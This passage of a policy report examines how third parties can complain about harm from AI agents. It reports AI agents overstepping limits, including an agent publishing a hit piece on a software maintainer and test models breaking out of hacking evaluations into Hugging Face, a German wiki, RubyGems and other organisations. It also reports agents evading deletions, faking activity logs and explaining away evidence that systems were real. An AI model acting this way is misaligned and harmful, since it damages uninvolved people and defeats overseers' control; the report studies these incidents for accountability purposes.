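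### Are ordinary appeals enough?

People subject to an algorithm's decision may not need special rights about AI, because they already have rights to challenge decisions. An appeal can restore a wrongly lost benefit whether a clerk or a program made the mistake. In North Carolina, an applicant refused public assistance can appeal to a county hearing, then to a state hearing and finally to court, and can read the case file for the appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues accept all this and claim only that the state's AI policy adds nothing to these rights.

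Appealing works for a claimant who learns of the decision in time and can see what was wrong with it. In Michigan, some of the questionnaires went to accounts nobody was using, and those that arrived didn't explain why the claimant was under suspicion. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that even a claimant who does appeal has little reason to question the role of AI if nobody has disclosed it.

Appeals also deal with one decision at a time. Mobley alleges a pattern across more than 100 applications, which an appeal to any single employer could not have revealed. OQ used the ordinary route, through the data protection authority and then the courts, but her lender could not have explained the score, so she needed a rule that applied to the company that had calculated it.

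## What happened when AI agents harmed third parties?

OQ and Derek Mobley could each name a company to complain about, but Scott Shambaugh did not know who was running the AI agent that published an attack on him in February 2026. Later that year, it emerged that AI models under test had broken into organisations that had no part in the tests, or had filled their websites with junk. These cases are unusually well documented, so it is possible to follow them through each step of the complaint path.

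### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a big open-source library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Anyone can propose a change to its code, and PC Gamer reported that the volunteers had been dealing with a large number of AI-generated proposals. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement for a task reserved for human contributors. Shambaugh closed the proposal, a routine step.

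The account belonged to an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw. It replied with a link to its own blog, where it had published 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of posts on The Shamblog, reconstructs the timing from the account's public record on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in, and nobody switched it off during the remaining 51. In that time it posted an apology but left the attack online, and afterwards it kept proposing code to other projects.

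Shambaugh had signs from the start that he was dealing with an AI agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) mentions one of them, a crustacean emoji on the profile, which suggested OpenClaw. Shambaugh worried most about searches for his name. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he expected a human reader to be confused at first but then click through to GitHub and understand. He was less sure that another AI agent would.

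He had nobody to complain to, so he published an appeal on his blog asking people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. They could reply anonymously, but to prove ownership they had to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This only worked if the operator wanted to come forward.

### What the operator admitted

Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator. According to The Shamblog, this person described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator said it ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator also reported switching between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

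Cobbe and colleagues describe supply chains in which responsibility is scattered because many companies are involved. In this case, one person at home scattered it by running an agent on several companies' models. If Shambaugh had complained to one of those companies, its records would have shown only part of the agent's work. The operator was also the user, and there was no deployer.

The operator claimed to have supervised the agent very little. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the bad reaction to its attack, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for those six days.

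Shambaugh gave his own odds on what had happened:

- **75%** that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval.
- **20%** that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it.
- **5%** that there was no autonomous agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it.

He had decent reasons for favouring the first. The agent worked through the night, it produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them, and the apology doesn't fit somebody trolling for fun. But the operator could have sent it messages throughout the 59 hours, and the only logs show its activity on GitHub. The confession is also hard to rely on. One line reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably because the operator left out a "not".

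Even within the 75%, it isn't clear why the agent was so combative. The operator shared the file of plain-English instructions that set its personality, which told it not to be an asshole but also said "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared, so even the person best placed to explain the attack couldn't fully explain it. Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people assume. For his purposes he is right, since he needed the same correction whether or not a person had ordered the post.

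He got part of a remedy. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record, and the account soon became inactive. He thought the operator's apology was half-hearted. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he didn't want a witch hunt.

Shambaugh was wronged a second time that week. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story, and he discovered that its article quoted him saying things an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the mistake, and the reporter apologised under their own name. Shambaugh still wanted a fuller explanation, but he knew whom to ask. Both wrongs made AI-written falsehoods about him public, and the proper correction came from the party with a name and a reputation to protect.

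### Hugging Face finds an intruder

AI companies test how well their models can hack before deciding how to release them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of such a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Models Put AI Security Controls on Trial*.

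From then on, OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation, contributed to its published post-mortem and gave it access to models for improving its defences (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that industry executives demanded more detail and that a security company published a table of what OpenAI had not yet explained.

The incident affected third parties besides Hugging Face. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. Modal Labs, another technology company, said it had been affected too, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services, so people whose accounts the models had used would have to rely on those services to tell them.

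### A moderator deletes pages for six weeks

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board to swap answers to test questions. The site's moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and then spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, according to Business Today (2026). That came to tens of hours. The agents made backup pages to get around the deletions.

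The moderator could see the damage and most of the evidence because the edits were public. About half the accounts had names that hinted at OpenAI, but anyone can choose a name like "OpenAIResearcher". Two outside researchers linked the accounts to OpenAI in late August while searching the web for stray agents. Seetharaman and Satter reported the researchers' findings on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, along with two insiders' account that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

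OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that story appeared, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The researchers also found that the activity had stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. They inferred that employees had seen the pages and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI stopped the harm without telling the person who had been cleaning it up.

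On 9 September, Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, said OpenAI still hadn't contacted him (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). By then the European Commission had confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, though it wouldn't say when the report had arrived. OpenAI had apparently reported the incident to a regulator without contacting the wiki's host.

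OpenAI's explanation is based on how it classified the two events. It treated Hugging Face as a security incident because it had affected the security of OpenAI and others, and it disclosed its role the day after making the connection. It treated the wiki as "misalignment", meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions, and considered it similar to behaviour it had already disclosed (eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* sets out the distinction). The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed has a similar gap. It sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki fits neither category cleanly.

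This is modular scoping by kind of harm. Both categories describe what went wrong from the company's side, and neither takes into account whether a stranger has lost tens of hours. OpenAI's position has some merit, because notes on a dormant wiki are much less serious than a break-in, and the company disputes that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to hacking. But emailing the host would have taken almost no effort.

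The wiki incident is also relevant to whether modularity or incentives do more to shut third parties out. OpenAI had built the models, set the tests and run the agents, so no supplier was keeping information from it. The wiki's moderator still heard nothing, which counts against the idea that having one company handle every stage would fix the problem.

### RubyGems waits four months

RubyGems distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May 2026, a member of its security team announced a major attack, and RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew at that point who was responsible. By the next day, RubyGems had stopped the attack and removed more than 500 packages, according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*. A board member called it a coordinated spam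 campaign. The suspension also affected programmers who wanted to publish a first package that week, because they couldn't sign up.

Four months later, three researchers published a report arguing that OpenAI's agents had very probably carried out the attack. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and they targeted the same sort of files as the agents on the German wiki. The researchers said OpenAI had not told RubyGems. If that was true, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own logs after two similar incidents, or it had found the attack and not disclosed it.

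In mid-September OpenAI was investigating a report linking AI agents to the attack on RubyGems (Kovacs 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). The evidence is circumstantial, but it is fairly persuasive because the attack resembles the wiki incident, in which OpenAI has admitted its part. RubyGems had skilled people who ended the attack within about a day, but they couldn't tell whose agents they were fighting.

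### Four organisations hear from Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents, although the earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said the company was working with those two to repair the damage and still trying to contact the third.

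The harm varied across the three incidents. At one organisation, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another incident spread to 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company that the model had not set out to attack. Anthropic blamed all three incidents partly on a misunderstanding with the outside company that had built the tests. Modularity played a part, since the misunderstanding arose where the two companies' work met.

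In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It had found the incident only in August, in records its first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It said it had notified everyone affected.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. In its first report, it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, which appeared to believe that the real systems were part of an exercise. After reviewing the incidents more closely, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It regretted taking the models' stated beliefs at face value. An organisation that settled its complaint in July would have relied on an explanation that it could not independently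 check and that Anthropic partly withdrew within two months.

Outside reviewers can help with that. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access for at least eight weeks, including to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. The outside review of the Hugging Face case was much narrower. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and gave the investigators only a few days on site. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, pointed out that outside reviewers depend on the companies for access and have to stay on good terms with them.

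### Who had leverage?

The table follows each case as far as the published record goes. "Part" and "inside" have the same meanings as in the earlier tables.

| Link | Shambaugh | Hugging Face | DseWiki | RubyGems | Anthropic's four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At once | On finding the intruder | After three months | After four months | After weeks or months |
| Named responsible party | No | Yes, within days | Yes, thanks to outsiders | Probably, thanks to outsiders | Yes |
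| Standing | Part, with GitHub | Yes | None offered by 9 September | Unclear | Yes |
| Evidence | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part |
| Body with power to act | Part | Yes | Inside | Inside | Yes |
| Remedy | Part | Part | Agents stopped, no help with the clean-up | Its own clean-up | Part |

Hugging Face fared far better than DseWiki, and the obvious explanation is that it had more leverage. It had a security team that could find the intruder, a public voice, and business with the same AI developers who were demanding answers from OpenAI, while the wiki's moderator could only delete the junk. But a break-in at a major platform is also much more serious than junk on a quiet website, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from leverage.

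Two of the other cases suggest that leverage isn't the only factor in whether affected parties learn what happened. RubyGems was well organised and well known, yet it waited longer than the wiki to learn who was probably responsible. The organisations in Anthropic's tests had applied no pressure, since the ones Anthropic reached didn't know that anything had happened. They found out because Anthropic searched for incidents, which it did only after OpenAI's admission had put pressure on the whole industry. Hugging Face's leverage may therefore have helped these organisations too.

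Shambaugh had no legal department, but he was better prepared than a typical volunteer. He already followed OpenClaw, had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and could spend hours writing a reply on the day of the attack. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. The operator came forward after the story had spread widely. A volunteer who thought an obsessive human had written the post, or who couldn't write well in English, would probably have fared worse and never heard from the operator.

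### Small costs for many people

Most harm from agents may be much more mundane than this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a reporter called Michael Chen. The request seemed slightly off because the questions were loaded and Calvin could answer only in writing. He passed it to a colleague at another organisation, who ran it through an AI detector. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, the site behind the request had published nearly 100 articles, with real quotations gathered under the names of invented writers. (A super PAC is an American political fundraising group.) It isn't clear how closely anyone supervised the bots, so they may not meet a strict definition of an agent.

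Each person who answered lost perhaps half an hour and gave a quotation that went to nobody. Few would complain even if they found out. If 1,000 people each spent six minutes on a message like this one, they would lose 100 hours in total, probably more than the wiki's moderator lost, but none of them would have lost enough to write a letter about it.

OpenAI's agents caused similar small harms to other websites. Satter and Seetharaman reported that the agents had left messages on more than ten other sites, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal pages of two Polish tech workers. The reporters described this as closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI didn't directly answer when asked whether it was contacting the owners. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its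 wikis and loaded its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the affected party was again the one that found the problem.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how common such cases are, and the known ones can't provide an estimate. They came to light because somebody had unusual skill or went looking, so their number mostly reflects how much people have searched. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers finding new sites within hours of the first report on the German wiki. One investigator counted 18 previously undisclosed sites and another group counted 23. Sydney Von Arx, who had helped to find the wiki, said "we have no idea how much is out there".

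Incident databases don't solve this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, and at least three of its entries cover the 2026 takeover of the German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), merges it with the Hugging Face attack. Anyone counting entries would therefore count the takeover three times, twice under the wrong year.

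The closest thing to a rate comes from Anthropic's first review, which found that six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, had entered real systems. But these were hacking tests, in which the company had told the models to attack something and had switched off its usual safeguards, so the figure gives almost no indication of how often an agent causes harm during everyday tasks such as booking a plumber. The much larger second search looked for cases of similar severity, so it would have missed smaller harms such as a lost morning's work.

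Shambaugh's is the only main case in which a member of the public had left an agent to do ordinary work. The intrusions show what capable models can do to outsiders when containment fails, and how slowly word of it can spread. But they are poor evidence about the millions of routine tasks that businesses and individuals now give to agents, where the harm would be smaller and the person harmed would be less likely to suspect an agent.

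## Where can a third party complain about an AI agent today?

Someone harmed by an AI agent will usually complain first where the damage appeared, and try elsewhere only if that fails. Paul, who lost his seat when Anna's agent cancelled his flight, would start with the airline. After that he could try the company whose network the agent used, the developer of the model, a regulator or a public database of AI incidents. All of these take complaints or reports from the public in some form, but hardly any publish figures on what happens to them.

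### The site where the agent acted

A website's owner can often repair the damage without knowing what caused it. An airline can rebook a passenger, and a wiki can restore a page. The owner also has the first useful evidence, which is the time of the action, the account that performed it and the internet address it came from. Paul should therefore ask the airline how somebody cancelled his booking. If the request came from a data centre while he was giving a talk, the staff may believe that he didn't send it.

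A site can only control what happens on its own pages, though. Fortune reported that agents made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki that OpenAI's models took over. The moderator could keep deleting pages but had no way to switch the agents off. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer, according to eSecurity Planet.

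The plumbers can complain more easily than Paul because the agent emailed their cancellations from the letting agency's own mailbox. They can ring the agency, and a reasonable manager might pay them for the lost morning. They don't need a law on AI for this, as long as the deployer answers the phone.

### The network's abuse contact

Every public internet address belongs to a block registered to some organisation, such as a broadband company or a cloud provider. Public registers list an "abuse contact" for these blocks, which site owners have long used to report spam and hacking. The procedure is the same for an agent:

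1. The site owner takes the internet address and the exact time from the site's log.
2. They look up the address in a public register and send the log entries to the abuse contact.
3. The provider works out which customer was using the address at that time.
4. It warns the customer, disconnects them or does nothing.

This can work well when an agent runs on its developer's own servers. eSecurity Planet reported that researchers investigating the wiki found traffic from the service ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages. But if an agent runs on a rented server, the complaint reaches only the cloud company, which will probably forward it to its customer without telling the complainant who that is. The agents on the wiki also discussed using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A complaint about Tor traffic would reach whoever ran the last relay, who wouldn't know where the traffic came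 from.

Paul can't take even the first step, because the airline has the log. The EU's Digital Services Act helps people complain about illegal content, because it requires ordinary web hosts as well as social networks to accept reports of it. It doesn't cover a cancelled booking, which isn't content. There seem to be no published figures on abuse reports about AI agents, and a network provider often couldn't tell that an agent was involved.

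### The model developer's report form

The large AI developers accept reports from outsiders, but they designed their forms mainly for things a model has written or drawn. OpenAI asks people using its *Report Content* form for links where available, a detailed explanation if the content is illegal and, if possible, the specific law it breaks. It says the person should receive an acknowledgement. If OpenAI acts on content that broke its policies, it notifies the content's owner but doesn't promise to tell the person who complained.

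People can report, without an account, a ChatGPT conversation that a user has shared by link, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. But OpenAI offers its complaint form about the UK's Online Safety Act to "a UK user", and the Australian equivalent to users who live in Australia. Someone who is depicted in a shared conversation but has never used ChatGPT could report the content. On that wording, though, they couldn't use either form to complain about how OpenAI handles such reports.

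In *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, Anthropic invites "a user or member of the public" to report content that another user has shared or that the person received in an answer from Claude. The page gives no time limit for a reply. Website owners can also ask Anthropic to stop one of their pages from appearing in Claude's answers if they prove that they own the address. People can report safety problems by email, but Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem, and Paul doesn't know what Anna typed.

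Google takes legal complaints about its Gemini chatbot through the same reporting tool as complaints about its other products, so a complainant must first choose the product. Someone with a screenshot of a Gemini answer can do this easily, but someone whose booking was cancelled by a start-up's agent wouldn't know whether Gemini was involved.

OpenAI has one programme that explicitly covers agents, a safety bug bounty. It accepts reports of risks such as text from an attacker that can "reliably hijack" somebody's agent. But it is for researchers who can demonstrate a weakness, and Paul has a single incident that he can't repeat.

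The only available test of how OpenAI answers such reports is discouraging. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. Its researchers obtained harmful answers about suicide and eating disorders and reported 20 of them through OpenAI's form. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says that OpenAI sent only one reply within two weeks, which came after seven days and didn't identify the report it was about.

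This small test consisted of 20 reports sent on one day from one account about two conversations, so the staff may have treated them as duplicates. The form may also have improved since. But the complainant had an account and the exact text of every answer, which is much more than most third parties affected by an agent would have.

Anthropic publishes better figures, though they concern users. It reports that from July to December 2025 it received about 52,000 appeals from people it had banned and overturned about 1,700 of the bans, or roughly 3%. There doesn't seem to be a similar count of reports from outsiders, so nobody can tell whether outsiders do better or worse than banned users.

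### A data protection complaint

Data protection law gives third parties a right to an answer, which the developers' forms mostly don't. In March 2025, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained to Norway's data protection authority because ChatGPT had described him as a convicted child murderer. It had mixed the invented crime with true details, such as his home town. The campaign group noyb, which supported him, argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate.

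A third party usually complains to the company first. In the EU, they can ask it for the data it holds about them and demand that it correct anything false. The company normally has one month to respond, with up to two more for difficult requests. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the person can complain to a data protection authority, which can issue binding orders. If they hear nothing from the authority for three months, they can go to court.

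Correction is hard with a chatbot because there may be no stored sentence to edit. In an earlier noyb case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said that it could block information about the person but couldn't correct it. Blocking would stop the falsehood but also remove true answers. Anthropic's documentation listed one inbox for erroneous answers and another for requests to correct personal data. Someone who reported a false answer about themselves to the first inbox would be giving product feedback, not exercising the legal rights that the second is for.

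The same law could help Paul, whose name and booking reference are personal data. He could make an access request to the airline for its record of the cancellation. The airline might withhold details that identify somebody else, but it could reveal enough to show that the cancellation came from a company's servers. If that led him to the start-up, he could ask what its agent had done with his data. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, such as planning a family holiday, but not a company that supplies the agent.

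Since June 2026, UK law has required organisations that decide how to use personal data to provide a way to complain about that use, such as an online form. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, look into it without undue delay and tell the person the outcome. The duty applies whether or not the person is a customer. It's the closest thing in force to a general complaint channel for third parties.

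Data protection law covers only personal data. The letting agency's record of a plumber's name and appointment probably counts, but the plumber is complaining about a lost morning, and correcting the record wouldn't pay for it. Data protection authorities can order a company to change its practices, but a person who wants compensation generally has to negotiate or sue.

### A complaint under the EU AI Act

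Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises AI products, if they have grounds to think somebody has broken the Act. They don't need to be a customer or to have suffered harm. Of the channels covered here, this one has the least restrictive rules on who can complain.

Paul's complaint is difficult because cancelling the wrong flight doesn't obviously break the Act. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and agents don't automatically count as high-risk, as *Regulating AI Agents* explains. A system qualifies if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, which don't include booking travel. Even for agents that qualify, the duties won't start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the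 type of system.

The plumbers might have a better case. Article 50 requires developers to ensure that people dealing directly with an AI system know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. If the agent exchanged messages with a plumber without disclosing that it was an AI, he could report that. Paul never communicated with Anna's agent, so this rule doesn't help him.

A valid complaint may achieve little for the person who makes it, because Article 85 requires the authority to take it into account in its supervision but not to decide the case or obtain a remedy. The complainant may also pick the wrong authority. The EU's AI Office shares enforcement with the national regulators, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that agents complicate the division of work between them. Another article of the AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's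 developer, but it doesn't give that right to people harmed by what those companies build.

### Who has to report an incident?

Incident-reporting laws can look like complaint channels because some have a form for the public, but their purpose is to inform regulators.

In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers, meaning the developers of high-risk systems, to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that notices a serious incident must first inform the provider. The article gives the injured person no role in this process, and because it depends on the high-risk classification, it will have little effect until the high-risk rules apply.

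Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign a separate, voluntary EU code of practice. Under its ninth commitment, signatories should give users and third parties clear channels for reporting serious incidents (summarised in Future of Life Institute, 2025). Signatories report an incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, send updates every four weeks until it is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Their reports must identify the affected parties, but this doesn't ensure that anyone contacts those parties, as the case of the German wiki showed.

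US federal law does not require anyone to report incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the three laws define the term identically. The table applies the definition's four categories to the Hugging Face intrusion. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training.)

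| Category | What makes it reportable | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

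Press accounts often mention only the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but those apply to one category. In another, where a developer loses control of a model, a single injury is enough. The intrusions of 2026 fell short mainly because they damaged computer systems and wasted people's time without physically hurting anyone.

The fourth category is harder to rule out. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have used deception, but public reports didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That strengthens the case for deception, but it doesn't settle whether the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest element to satisfy.

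At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI intrusion hadn't met the threshold for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The takeovers of the German wiki and RubyGems caused even less of the damage the laws cover. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose them, according to an article in *MIT Technology Review* summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

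### California's public portal

Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where they and developers can file confidentially. But a third party would struggle to supply the required information. The text of the law on Counsel Stack requires the portal to record the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as critical, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. RubyGems couldn't have answered the question about internal use in May, when it didn't know whose software was attacking it.

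The office must review reports from developers, but the law only allows, and does not require, it to review reports from the public. Reports of critical incidents are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary for the legislature and the governor of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary need not mention or count reports the office chose not to review.

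The number of reports the portal has received isn't known. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked at the August hearing whether there had been any, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, and gave no number (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He also acknowledged that the state had learned of the recent intrusions from the companies' voluntary disclosures, which Bauer-Kahan thought would probably be more useful than anything the law produced.

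The law also leaves out many decision subjects because it doesn't cover systems that governments use to score people or accuse them of fraud (CalMatters, 2025). It would not have covered Michigan's false accusations.

Many now agree that the thresholds are too high for their purpose. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report should be required when it would change the government's understanding of a risk, and that officials need powers to investigate. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In November, the state proposed wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

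These changes would give regulators more information, and a shutdown order could protect outsiders from further harm. But regulators wouldn't necessarily tell the people affected, and the report California requires doesn't have to identify them. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, which would help the next company in RubyGems' position but wouldn't compensate RubyGems itself.

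California, Alabama, Montana and a coalition of 15 other states are trying to get information from OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Newsroom America. Legislators wrote those laws for customers misled by a company, so the laws don't easily cover an uninvolved website either.

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database, which supplied data for several studies of AI harm, accepts suggestions from anyone. Its editors review each submission, which is generally based on a published report. This process works for a deepfake that made the news, but Paul would first have to persuade a journalist to cover the cancellation or write about it himself.

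A database can reveal a pattern when each victim has seen only one case. The AI Incident Database's founder cites a *Guardian* report, based on the database's analysis, that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". But he thinks the effort to collect safety data is probably at an impasse unless companies' lawyers and engineers work together more closely. Companies hold the useful information, and a public database can't require them to share it.

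Classification also matters, especially when a machine does it. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is an AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor from the end of July. It classifies the escape as a "hazard", meaning that harm could plausibly follow, on the grounds that there was no sign of actual harm, although Hugging Face had announced its break-in two weeks earlier. Anyone who searched the monitor only for incidents would have missed this entry.

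### Would it help if more people knew about these channels?

One can reasonably argue that the existing channels are adequate but little known. Anthropic's form is open to the public, OpenAI accepts some reports without a login, and data protection authorities can issue binding orders. After the *Google Spain* ruling, people sent Google huge numbers of delisting requests, and the company dealt with them. Low awareness may also help explain why New York received only two complaints about hiring software. A public awareness campaign would cost much less than a new agency and could start immediately.

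This argument is fairly convincing for depicted people. They usually have a link or a screenshot, the content names them, and both the developers' forms and data protection law suit their problem. More publicity would probably help many of them.

It would do much less for Paul. Suppose he knew about every channel and tried them in order. Most of them would send him away to find something that another one holds. The airline would tell him that somebody had entered the correct reference. The abuse contact would ask for a log that the airline has. The model developer would ask for a link to some content, or enough detail to reproduce the fault. A data protection authority would probably tell him to complain first to the organisation that used his data, but he can't name that organisation. A report to the market surveillance authority would have to involve a breach of the AI Act, a report to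 California would have to involve a critical safety incident, and a report to a database would have to include a published account.

The Future Society (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the regulators' perspective after a roundtable on serious AI incidents. The problems named in its headings include fragmented accountability along the supply chain and response capacity that "exists on paper only".

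Publicity therefore helps people who don't know that a channel exists. Most bystanders instead need somebody who can connect the airline's log to the start-up's account. The operator of the site where the agent acted is in the best position to start, because it has the log and often already knows the person who was harmed. If the airline passed Paul's complaint to the network provider, and the provider had to deliver it to the start-up, he could get an answer without learning Anna's name. These channels don't require either company to pass the complaint on.

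The table rates each channel for third parties to an AI agent who live where the channel operates. "Part" and "inside" mean the same as before.

| Channel | Notice | Named responsible party | Standing | Evidence | Body with power to act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site where the agent acted | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Network's abuse contact | No | Inside | Part | Inside | Part | Part |
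| Model developer's form | No | Inside | Part | Inside | Part | Part |
| Data protection complaint | Part | Part | Yes, for personal data | Part | Yes | Part |
| AI Act, Article 85 | No | Inside | Yes, for a breach of the Act | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| California's portal | No | Inside | Part | Inside | No | No |
| Public incident database | Part | Part | Part | Part | No | No |

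## Can a third party sue over what an AI agent did?

A court can order a company to pay for Paul's lost seat, which few complaint channels can do. But he would first have to show that someone he had never dealt with owed him a legal duty. English and American courts once rejected most such claims, and how they came to accept them is the closest precedent for AI.

### How manufacturers came to owe a duty to strangers

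In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English mail coach broke down and left its driver lame. Wright had a contract with the Postmaster General to keep the coach in good repair. The driver worked for a different contractor and had no agreement with Wright, so the court rejected his claim. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, worried that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger, and even a passer-by hurt when a coach overturned. Critics of the all-affected principle make much the same objection, that there is no obvious limit to who would be included.

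New York's highest court took a different view in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick he had bought from a dealer when a wooden wheel collapsed. Buick argued that it owed a duty only to the dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer must take care if its product will be dangerous when badly made and it knows that people other than the first buyer will use it. Another company had made the wheel, but Buick was still liable because it should have inspected the wheel before selling the car.

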